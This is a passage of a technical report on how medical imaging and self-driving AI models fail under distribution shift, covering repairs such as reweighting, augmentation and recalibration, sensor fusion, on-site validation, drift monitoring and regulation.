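Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, propose minimum rates instead of equality. A screening programme might require a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group, and missing more cancers in the best-performing group would not help it meet that requirement. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes methods that prevent any group from losing accuracy, including one that sends some cases to a person. Sending cases to a person can work if that person is better at them than the model and has time for them. With any method, reporting every group's performance before and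 after the change would expose levelling down.

### The limits applied to documented failures

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the published evidence, not findings by the investigators.

| Failure | Did suitable groups exist in training? | Could reweighting plausibly have helped? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs without a drain | Yes, but the training images had no drain labels | Yes, somewhat. Last-layer retraining gave a small gain | The dataset is public, but the drain labels and mix of cases behind most commercial models are private |
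| Tissue slides from an unseen hospital | No. The training data had other hospitals only | Unlikely. Group DRO gave no gain | The data are public. How much of the fall comes from staining, scanning or patients is uncertain |
| Mammography software change | Perhaps not, if the new software came after the training images | Unlikely. New thresholds dealt with the main problem | Which software versions the developer's images came from |
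| Camera glare | Probably, since glare is common on roads | Only if the vehicle ahead was still visible in the image | How many glare examples Tesla used, and where it set the warning threshold |
| Flooded roads | Possibly, though floods on fast roads are rare | Unlikely to fix the main fault, because the car detected the water and kept going | Whether a learned model or a written rule made it continue, and how many floods were in the data |
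| Freeway construction zones | Probably for roadworks in general, less certainly for closed freeway lanes | Plausibly for missed signs, but less so where the software gave priority to other hazards | How many closures Waymo trained on, and what the "unusual circumstances" were |

Private data could most easily change the conclusion for construction zones. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo had a million freeway recordings and 500 of them showed closed lanes. Giving closures half the total weight would make each one count about 2,000 times as much as an ordinary recording, and the network might memorise those 500 scenes. With 50,000 closures, each would need only 19 times the weight of an ordinary recording. Reweighting would then be a reasonable first attempt, as long as Waymo tested the network on closures at places that weren't in the training data.

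## Other repairs: wider data, pretraining, local adjustment and extra sensors

If a training set has only a few hundred closed lanes, or no images from a hospital's new scanner, reweighting groups can't supply the missing examples. Developers can instead collect data from more places, imitate the missing conditions or start from a large pretrained model. A hospital can also adjust a finished model to its own patients, and a car maker can add sensors that still work when the cameras fail.

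### Training on more hospitals or cities

A network trained at one hospital can rely on any feature that is consistent there, such as the look of one scanner's images. Data from a second hospital can make such features less useful and add kinds of patients that the first lacked. Adding such data raised accuracy on Koh and colleagues' tissue slides.

Adding training data from a second hospital can also create a shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict nine labels on four public chest X-ray datasets, separately and in pairs. They tested each model on two hospitals and measured accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients at each, which made four groups. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

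The likely cause is the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, in which a model recognises which hospital an X-ray came from and uses that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. In the Boston dataset, 6.8% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.3% in the NIH dataset. Features from models trained only to detect disease identified the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, even for hospitals that had supplied no training images.

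A model that uses this shortcut should improve on ill patients at the high-prevalence hospital and healthy patients at the other hospital, and get worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one.

Matching the two hospitals' disease rates by removing healthy patients from the low-prevalence hospital's data improved 45 of the 47 models, but only 33 of those 45 then beat the model trained on one hospital. Matching the rates made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded useful images.

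Median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for enlarged hearts, which suggests that the models classified too many ill patients as healthy. A lower threshold for these rare diseases might have changed some of the comparisons, and therefore the exact share of harmful additions. The practical lesson still holds, because it takes little effort to train a model with and without each new source and compare the worst groups.

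Driving data could produce the same kind of shortcut. If most recordings of closed lanes came from Phoenix, a network might partly learn to associate closures with desert roadsides. Adding data from more cities would also not fix a faulty rule, such as the one that sent Waymo's cars around stopped school buses.

### Imitating new stains, weather and rare scenes

Augmentation means altering training examples in ways that should not change the label, so the altered examples don't need new labels. A pathology developer can vary the colours of a slide so that the network trains on the same tumour in many stains and can't rely on one shade of pink. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that colour changes don't reproduce differences in optics, resolution or image compression, and can remove colour information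 that matters for diagnosis.

Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, used strong augmentation to train a small add-on to a pathology model. The model's features then contained less information about which dataset a slide came from.

For driving, a developer can add fog to a clear photograph if the distance to each object is known. In the standard model of fog, a pixel with clear-weather brightness J at distance d becomes

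I = J e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd)),

where A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. With β = 0.06 per metre, a car 20 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 5%. At 150 metres the figure is about 0.01%, which is too little to register in an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels. The developer should remove the label for that car, since a network trained to report it would be learning to guess. The formula also leaves out water on the lens, the glow of headlights and the way other drivers behave in fog.

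Rare scenes are harder to imitate because the other road users also have to behave plausibly. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns single-camera videos of unusual events, such as dashcam clips, into training data for driving models. Training on the generated scenes significantly improved how a driving model handled rare events in a simulator. This is promising, but the test doesn't show how much of this improvement would carry over to real roads, and a generator can still get the physics or the other drivers' behavior wrong.

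### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

A foundation model is a large network trained on a huge collection of images, usually without labels, and then adapted to many tasks. In pathology, developers often keep the network fixed and train a small classifier on its features. Pretraining without labels rewards a network for capturing any difference between images, including those between laboratories, so the features may remain sensitive to stain and scanner even when the training slides come from many laboratories.

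In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 pathology foundation models on PathoROB, a benchmark with slides from 34 medical centres. All 20 fell short on robustness. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, the hospital a slide came from could be predicted from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy.

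Their robustness index compares each image with the images whose features are most similar. It counts the neighbours that share its diagnosis but come from another hospital (SO), and those that share its hospital but have another diagnosis (OS):

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

A score of 1 means that only the diagnosis determines which images are similar, and a score of 0 means that only the hospital does. The model Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 on the benchmark's lymph-node slides, so for every neighbouring image that shared only the diagnosis, about 52 shared only the hospital.

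This information causes errors when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the classifier's training data, as they were for the early COVID-19 detectors. BIFOLD describes a classifier that labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue. Kömen and colleagues also found that models with a lower index tended to generalise worse. Evening out the stains and correcting the features afterwards reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

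Two research teams have since retrained the networks themselves. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They work for or with Waiv, a company that releases such models, and have not published the details of the method. The contrastive fine-tuning study describes its method, SPECTRA, in full and reports tests on seven models. The table gives the average index for four models that both teams used.

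| Model | Original | After Filiot and colleagues' method | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA uses a public set of tissue samples that a laboratory prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven machines. In each training step, the network gets 900 small areas of tissue under one combination of stain and scanner and the same 900 under another, and it learns to match each area with its counterpart. Because all 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, the network has to use the tissue itself to find the right match.

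The SPECTRA scores are slightly inflated because the researchers also used that index to decide when to stop training. But average AUC on 38 separate classification tasks also rose for all seven models. On PathoROB's own slides, accuracy hardly changed (−0.005 to +0.003), but those datasets are balanced across hospitals, so recognising the hospital does little to help a classifier. A developer whose cancer cases come mostly from one hospital should expect a larger benefit. Calibration got worse for several models, so a hospital would need to recheck the predicted probabilities after this kind of retraining.

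More pretraining data probably helps. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in the PathoROB tests. However, *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that variety matters more than volume.

The chest X-ray networks in Compton and colleagues' study had the same weakness, but they were pretrained on everyday photographs, so the results can't show whether a large model pretrained on X-rays would do better.

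### Driving models that reason in words

Vision-language driving models combine images with text, and many write out their reasoning before choosing an action. Their general knowledge is meant to help them in scenes that their driving data lack. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests this on real recordings of rare situations, including road closures, accidents and bad weather, and scores each planned path against several possible manoeuvres, good and bad.

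Three models without written reasoning scored between 2.74 and 3.52. Three of the four reasoning models did better, scoring 3.91, 4.69 and 5.06, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored 3.13. Even the better scores are modest, since scores between 3 and 5 correspond to errors such as ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

The reasoning itself may not explain the advantage. The models also differed in size and training data, and the paths changed little when the researchers turned the written reasoning into nonsense. Across ten reasoning models, including general-purpose ones, the actions in the text fully matched the planned path in 3% to 50% of scenes, and the highest-scoring model matched in 14%. When the text and the path disagreed, the written action was usually better. An engineer therefore can't rely on the text to explain why a car acted as it did, but making the car follow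 the written actions might improve its driving.

On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, a vision-language model called *BLUE* (2026) succeeded 59.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% for SimLingo, the model it builds on.

### Resetting the threshold at one hospital

A hospital often can't retrain a commercial product, but it may be able to change the operating threshold. This is the right repair when the model still ranks patients well but its scores have shifted. The contrastive fine-tuning study cites an experiment in which different scanners digitised the same slides, and the model's calibration changed between scanners while its AUC stayed largely the same.

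Suppose a breast-screening model gives healthy women an average score of 40 and women with cancer an average of 66. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 53. A software upgrade then raises every score by 5. The table shows the results for 10,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer.

| | Before the upgrade, threshold 53 | After the upgrade, threshold 53 | After the upgrade, threshold 58 |
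|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 90 | 96 | 90 |
| False alarms | 958 | 2,097 | 958 |
| Women flagged | 1,048 | 2,193 | 1,048 |

The upgrade more than doubles the number of false alarms, and the new threshold restores the old performance exactly. The hospital can estimate that threshold without knowing who has cancer. The product used to flag about 10.5% of women, so the hospital sets the threshold just below the 105th highest score among 1,000 mammograms taken after the upgrade. With a sample of this size, the share flagged later should be between about 8.6% and 12.4%.

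This shortcut assumes that the patients have not changed. Suppose the same model is used in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, and the share rises to 20% while the scanner stays the same. If the clinic held the share flagged constant, it would correct for a scanner shift that had not happened, raising the threshold to about 59 and cutting sensitivity from 90% to 77%.

The hospital needs far fewer cases if it can produce both the old and new versions of the same image, because each pair shows directly how much the score has moved. If the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, 50 pairs are enough to estimate the average shift to within about 1.1 points, again without labels. A pathology laboratory can rescan old slides on a new machine. A screening programme can't repeat mammograms for this purpose, but it could reprocess the raw images if it had kept them.

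Checking sensitivity does require confirmed cases. If the product finds 90 of 100 local cancers at the new threshold, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 83% to 94%. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 100 cancers requires screening about 10,000 women, so a small hospital may have to pool its cases with others that use the same machine and software. Changing the threshold also cannot help a model that no longer ranks cancers above healthy scans. In the Swiss mammography study, separate thresholds cut false alarms, but the product still missed many cancers on the Philips machine.

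### Recalibration and fine-tuning on local cases

Recalibration corrects the predicted probabilities. A common method converts the model's probability p into log-odds and fits two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of the corrected probability = a + b × log-odds of p.

The number a raises or lowers all the predictions, and b makes them more or less extreme. If only the prevalence has changed, b stays at 1, and the hospital can calculate a from the old and new prevalences without labelling any images. In the earlier example, where prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, a is −ln 11, or about −2.4.

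If the cause of the shift is unknown, the hospital has to estimate a and b from labelled patients. With 100 ill patients and many more healthy ones, the 95% interval for a alone corresponds to an error in the odds of at least 20% in either direction. Estimating b as well adds more uncertainty. A few dozen ill patients may be enough to detect a large error, but a hospital that makes decisions from the exact probabilities needs hundreds. As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't improve the AUC.

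Fine-tuning continues the network's training on local images and can improve the ranking. The number of cases needed depends on how much of the network changes, and no single number suits every model even when only the last layer is refitted. Le and colleagues used 240 images for this, while Izmailov and colleagues used more than 11,000. A team can find its own number by setting aside a local test set, fine-tuning on 50, 100, 200 and 400 cases, and stopping when performance on the test set levels off.

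The number of parameters SPECTRA changes is less than 5% of the network's total. It needs matching images from different stains or scanners, but no diagnoses. A laboratory that replaces its scanner might use the same idea with slides scanned on both machines, though the published results come from a much broader set of stains and scanners.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model local shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, for example, a model could have learned to associate pneumonia with the machines used on the wards. The fine-tuned model may perform worse at other hospitals than the original did. Because it is a new model, the hospital needs to test it again on patients whose data wasn't used in the fine-tuning.

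### What radar and lidar add

When glare or fog hides a vehicle from the camera, none of these changes to the model can recover it, but another sensor may still detect it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and radar sends out radio waves, so neither needs daylight. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) notes that rain and fog scatter and weaken lidar's pulses but affect radar much less.

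In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) tested combinations of sensors on K-Radar, a set of Korean driving recordings, using the same trained network for every combination. The table gives average precision for cars, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the network finds more of the cars with fewer false detections.

| Sensors | Normal weather | Sleet | Heavy snow |
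|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 40.7 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Camera and lidar | 78.3 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 78.8 | 74.2 | 65.8 |

Adding radar to a camera and lidar gained only half a point in normal weather, but 10 points in sleet and almost 9 in heavy snow. Scores can be compared only within a column because the scenes differ between columns, so radar's higher score in snow doesn't mean that snow improves its performance.

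Each sensor has weaknesses. Radar has low resolution and can't read signs or tell a red light from a green one. Snow can build up on a lidar and block it. When Paek and Kong simulated a damaged lidar, the score for all three sensors across all weather fell from 79.3 to 58.9. Heavy snow can also affect several sensors at once, so two sensors that each miss 5% of cars may together miss more than the 0.25% expected if their failures were unrelated.

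These results don't measure glare or darkness separately. *SAMFusion* (2025) compares detectors that combine data from several sensors, both by day and at night. In its example images, all of them work well by day, but most of the older ones miss or misplace many objects at twilight and at night. These few images are weak evidence, but they suggest that more sensors don't help much if the software combines their data badly.

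Adding a sensor can make detection worse. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to a detector that used lidar and radar. The detection score rose from 77.0 to 80.2 when the camera's view was clear, but fell from 59.0 to 55.6 when snow, rain or fog covered the whole image. They then trained the network to estimate how reliable each part of the image was and to reduce the influence of unreliable parts by up to 80%. With this change, the score was 80.4 with a clear view and 59.0 with a covered one, the same as without the camera. Only nine of the 58 recordings had a fully covered camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

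### The argument for cameras alone

Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, argue that a car should drive with cameras alone. People drive by sight, and road signs, signals and markings are designed for human eyes. Cameras also provide much more detail than radar. If camera and radar readings conflict, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can cause a crash or a sudden stop. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which can then record rare scenes that a smaller fleet would seldom capture.

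Human drivers show that sight can be enough for driving at roughly a human level. But people also crash in fog, and careful drivers slow down when they can't see. A camera-only car can also slow down if it detects that its view is poor, but this detection apparently failed in several of the Tesla crashes under investigation.

The argument about disagreement has some support. Park and colleagues found that a bad sensor can make the others less useful, but the bad sensor in their test was the camera, and weighting its image by reliability solved the problem. In Paek and Kong's tests, adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score for cars in each of the conditions above, but lowered the score for buses and trucks in sleet from 72.1 to 69.2.

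Neither study is a fair test of Tesla's system. Paek and Kong's camera-only network scored 14.9 for cars in normal weather, but it used a single front camera and was trained on a small set of recordings, while Tesla uses several cameras and far more data. A better test would run one strong multi-camera network with and without radar on the same glare and fog scenes, and count both missed vehicles and unnecessary braking.

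The large fleet is the best argument for cameras, because many failures have little to do with missing sensor data. Wagner and colleagues think the main obstacle in self-driving is making decisions in rare situations, not perception. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, and they still drove into closed lanes and passed school buses. More recordings could help a car handle an odd arrangement of cones that its camera can already see.

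Wider data, pretraining and local adjustment can't help when the image contains no trace of the vehicle ahead. For dense fog, the measured results support adding radar or keeping the car off the road. A camera-only system is easier to defend if its operational design domain excludes such conditions and the car can reliably detect when it has entered them.

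## Checking a model on site and monitoring it in use

A fix that works on a developer's test data can still fail on one hospital's patients or one city's streets, and a model that works at first can fail after a software upgrade. Hospitals and fleet operators therefore have to test a model where it will be used, before its output affects anyone, and keep checking it afterwards.

### Accepting a model at a hospital

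A hospital can test a model without risk to patients by running it silently. The software scores each new scan, but clinicians don't see the scores. A full check might take six steps:

1. Record the model's version and operating threshold, the scanners and their software versions, and the patients for whom the hospital wants to use the model.
2. Before seeing any results, set acceptance limits for each scanner and each important subgroup, such as a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false alarm rate.
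3. Run the model silently on consecutive recent cases, including poor images, and count the ones it rejects.
4. Compare its output with confirmed outcomes, such as biopsies and follow-up scans. A radiologist's report is a weaker standard, because a cancer that the radiologist missed would count as a false alarm if the model found it.
5. Go live only for the scanners and subgroups that met the limits.
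6. Repeat the check after any change to the scanner, its image processing or the model, before clinicians see the output again.

A model can do well on a small subgroup by luck, so it is safer to apply the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval. If the limit is a sensitivity of 80%, a model that finds 45 of 50 cancers fails because its interval starts at 79%, while one that finds 90 of 100 passes because its interval starts at 83%.

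Cases that are both recent and confirmed are hard to find. If a screening programme missed a woman's cancer last month, nobody may know for two years. The programme can partly get around this by running the model on two sets of mammograms. One set is from three years ago, so its outcomes are known and the programme can use it to measure sensitivity. The other is from last month, and although its outcomes aren't known yet, it shows how often the model flags or rejects images from the machines now in use. If the model flags 10% of the old set and 25% of the new one, the images or the patients have changed, and the sensitivity measured on the old set may no longer apply.

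Recent guidance also calls for repeated checks. Under *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, teams that refine a model should repeat every test they ran before its first use. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises pathology departments to assess every change of scanner, stain, workflow or software, revalidate the model where necessary, and keep a plan for returning to the previous version. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that keeps a model off clinicians' screens unless it has a label giving its performance by subgroup and the date of its last revalidation.

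### Taking a fleet to a new city or road type

A driving system can also run silently, planning a path while a person drives. Engineers can then look for places where the planned path differed from the one the driver took. But the system never carries out its plan, so the test can't show how other road users would have reacted or whether the car would have recovered from a mistake. The operator also needs a second stage, in which the system drives and a safety driver can take over.

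California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* rules, adopted in April 2026, set minimum requirements for checking self-driving cars before they operate in new conditions. A company with a permit must apply to amend it before its cars can operate in a new area, on a new type of road or at a top speed more than 15 mph higher. For ordinary cars, it must first drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended operational design domain. It must also update its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and wait for approval.

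Miles are a poor measure of experience with rare scenes. Suppose a car encounters a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles, or 25 times in 25,000 miles. Even if it stopped correctly every time, it could fail at up to 11% of the buses it encounters later. An operator should count encounters and set a limit for each important kind of scene, as a hospital does for each subgroup. If the cars have encountered too few closed freeway lanes, the operator can open the city's surface streets first and continue freeway tests with safety drivers.

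New software also needs testing, even on roads where the cars already drive. California's list of changes that require an amended permit does not include software releases for roads the permit already covers, so the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses would not have needed an amended permit. Operators have to run their own tests for each release, and should include scenes that earlier versions handled well.

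### Inputs, outputs and accuracy

After a model goes live, a hospital or operator can monitor three things.

| What to monitor | Needs confirmed outcomes | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No | New scanners, different patients, unusual weather | A change in the correct answer for the same image |
| Outputs | No | Scores that have moved, a jump in the share flagged | Errors that leave the mix of scores unchanged |
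| Accuracy | Yes | Whether the model makes more mistakes | Recent mistakes, and those in small subgroups |

To monitor images, the software first uses a network to compress each one into a list of numbers. It then compares a recent batch with a reference batch. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches.

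If both batches come from the same distribution, images in different batches are about as similar as images in the same batch, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the software shuffles the images between the two batches many times and recalculates the result each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the original.

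*A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports a real case of input monitoring. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, used a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients would need a hospital stay. In mid-2023, its monitoring detected a shift in one input, a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The data was a table of patient records, where a shift in one column is much easier to find and explain than a shift in millions of pixels.

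Monitoring a model's outputs takes less computation and can reveal a large change quickly. Suppose a breast-screening product normally flags 10 of every 100 mammograms. By chance, it would flag 20 or more in only about 1 of every 500 batches of 100. If a software upgrade tripled the rate, as one did in the British study by de Vries and colleagues, the product would almost certainly flag at least 20 of the next 100. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. The programme would need about 1,850 mammograms to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%.

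A company that supplies a model to many hospitals should monitor each one separately. If ten equally busy hospitals each flag 10% of patients and one of them rises to 20%, the overall rate rises only to 11%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated such a network with real breast images and a model that predicts whether treatment will eliminate a tumour. Its schemes for monitoring each site had F1 scores 1.4% to 10.3% higher than centralised monitoring.

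### The pandemic that hardly moved the AUC

The arrival of COVID-19 provided a natural test of monitoring. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They tracked the average AUC of a model that predicted 14 findings, and used MMD to compare batches of 500 images from different months.

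The AUC stayed nearly flat through the first wave of COVID-19. But a detector that combined image features with the model's outputs flagged one shift when COVID-19 arrived and another when the first wave ended, both after a delay. Some delay was inevitable because each batch covered at least 30 days.

This shows that a flat AUC doesn't rule out a large change in patients, though not that the model had become unsafe. The model may have recognised its 14 findings as well as before, in which case the AUC was correct and the alarm was for a harmless shift. But COVID-19 was not one of those findings, so the AUC could not measure whether the model was still useful for the patients now arriving. The reference labels had also been extracted from radiologists' reports by software, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can make such labels less reliable.

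Other results suggest that many shifts would go undetected. Kore and colleagues replaced some of the images in a batch with images of patients from one group and tested whether the combined detector raised an alarm. With 4,000 images per batch, it did so when they replaced 5% of the images with those of patients aged 18 to 35, which increased that group's share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%, which increased the group's share from 62% to about 73%. The researchers could not explain the difference.

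Batches of 4,000 images triggered an alarm once images of male patients had replaced 40% of the originals, but batches of 500 never did. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to fill a batch of 4,000. Testing smaller batches more often increases the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, 12 independent monthly tests have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes.

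A detected shift sometimes coincides with worse performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* tested a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. A drift test on the model's outputs responded to sudden changes in X-ray manufacturer and patient age, and less strongly to a change of department. The model's AUC fell under all three shifts. An alarm is therefore a good reason to collect and label recent cases, but not enough reason to retrain. *PRIME 2.0* advises finding the cause before retraining.

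### When outcomes take months

Measuring a drop in accuracy directly requires confirmed outcomes, which may arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated this with a mental-health model that processed 300 patients a day. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that compared the 22 inputs gave scattered alarms even before the decline, and those alarms didn't track the size of the decline.

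A monitor that received outcomes immediately raised an alarm soon after the decline began. A one-week delay in outcomes postponed the alarm by several rounds of testing. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, the monitor never raised an alarm during the simulation. It might have raised one in a longer simulation, but with a one-year delay the model would have processed 109,500 patients before the first outcome arrived.

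In imaging, missed disease often takes longer to discover than false alarms. A woman called back after screening may have a biopsy result within weeks, but a missed cancer may not be found until years later. Early outcomes can therefore make a model look better than it is. If a hospital raises the model's threshold too far, the share of positive findings that are correct may rise while the model misses more cancers.

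The hospital can shorten the wait by having specialists re-read a random sample of the scans the model called normal. This matters most if the software reports those scans without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual audits, which look for discrepancies between readers, are no longer available in that case. If specialists re-read 600 such X-rays and find no missed disease, the miss rate among all the X-rays the model calls normal is probably below about 0.5%, assuming the specialists don't overlook the same things as the model.

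The audit sample also has to reflect the current mix of patients. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts are false for men and 20% for women. An audit that always samples 90 men and 10 women would measure a false alert rate of 9.2%. If the department's patients changed to 90% women, the true rate would rise to 18.8%, but the audit would still measure 9.2%. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to show why a hospital that checks a model's accuracy should also monitor the model's inputs.

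Few hospitals have published their experience with such monitoring. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe Mayo Clinic's growing effort to monitor the 17 radiology algorithms it has developed and put into clinical use. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes common practice as manual and reactive, with staff relying on informal feedback, audits of past cases and incident reports.

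### Detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time

The methods above compare batches, so they can't protect the first patient on a new scanner or the first car in a fog bank. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks each input as it arrives. The simplest method treats low confidence in the model's answer as a warning, but a network can be highly confident about an image unlike any it was trained on. Another method measures how far the image's features are from those of the training images:

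d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the list of features for the new image, μ is the average list in training, and Σ records how the features vary together. Dividing by that variation makes a given difference count for more if the feature was nearly constant in training.

The developer then sets a threshold, often so that 95% of familiar images pass. This gives a 5% false alarm rate on images like those used to set it. At a hospital with a slightly different scanner, far more images could trigger an alarm, including many that the model reads correctly.

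OOD detection works best for inputs that look plainly different from the training data, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest model or a camera view full of fog. It is unlikely to catch a collapsed lung without a drain, because that X-ray looks ordinary and the training data contained others like it. The next table illustrates this with invented rates for 10,000 X-rays. In this example, 1% of the X-rays are unfamiliar, and the model misreads half of those and 4% of the familiar ones. The detector flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, whether or not the model misreads them.

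| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Misread by the model | 50 | 396 | 446 |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Both misread and flagged | 45 | 20 | 65 |

The detector finds nearly all unfamiliar images but only 15% of the model's errors, because most errors are on familiar-looking images. About 85% of its flags are false alarms, even though its false alarm rate is only 5%.

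Measured detection rates depend on the test conditions. The warning probes in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* caught about 70% of dangerous events on one set of simulated routes but as few as 50% on another, at similar false alarm rates. Those probes detected danger, not unfamiliar images, and a simulator can't reproduce every kind of glare or dirt on a lens. The counts of correct and incorrect warnings that NHTSA requested for Tesla's degradation detector would be more useful because they come from real cars. In imaging, Kore and colleagues' results are for whole batches, so they don't measure how often a detector would catch an individual bad image.

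### What each fallback costs

A warning helps only if there is a safer alternative. In a hospital, the usual one is to send the case to a clinician. In the example above, that means 585 readings to catch 65 errors, or nine per error. This adds little work if radiologists already read every scan, but much more if the hospital bought the software to avoid those readings. The clinician may also be unable to read a blurred image, in which case the patient needs a new scan.

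Handing control to a driver is riskier because the driver has only seconds to understand the situation. This fallback works only if the warning comes early and the driver is watching the road. In some of the Tesla crashes the warning did not come early, and in Tempe the driver was not watching the road.

A driverless car usually has to stop instead, which can also cause harm. When a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic signals on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Stopping at a dark signal may be sensible for a single car, but it can block a city's streets during an emergency when hundreds of cars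 do it together.

Unnecessary braking is itself dangerous. NHTSA investigated Cruise, another driverless taxi company, after several drivers rear-ended its cars when they braked hard. Moving again after a crash can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. Leaving the traffic lane after a crash is safer only if the car has detected that nobody is underneath it.

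Restricting the operational design domain avoids the emergency altogether but reduces service, as when Waymo gave up freeway trips. As with the flooded roads, it works only where the operator can recognise the danger in advance. A hospital can restrict a model more easily. If the software does badly on one mammography machine, the programme can switch it off there and have two radiologists read those images, as they would without AI. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting stopping thresholds beforehand, so that staff don't have to argue about them while a model is failing.

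### What American regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on planned updates to medical products, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can use such a plan to describe future changes to its software. Once the FDA has authorised the product with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. *PRIME 2.0* adds that the plan should include the protocol for making the changes.

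The plan is optional and covers only the manufacturer's changes to the product. It doesn't cover a hospital's switch to a new scanner, so it doesn't replace local checks. Those checks may matter even more under a plan, because the software can change more often. A hospital should ask for notice of every update and for time to run the new version silently alongside the old one.

For vehicles, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current crash-reporting duties. They apply to companies named in the agency's order, and cover both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's, that were active within 30 seconds of the crash. A company must report a crash within five days of learning that it involved a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment or a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. For driverless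 systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing after the crash.

Driverless companies must report less serious crashes monthly if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. They must also report crashes with less damage if their vehicle was the only one involved or struck something else. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. Companies therefore don't have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus or drives into a closed lane without hitting anything, although they must still report any safety defect they identify. The regulator relies on complaints and news stories to learn about some of the failures that matter most, such as the media report that led to the first school-bus investigation.

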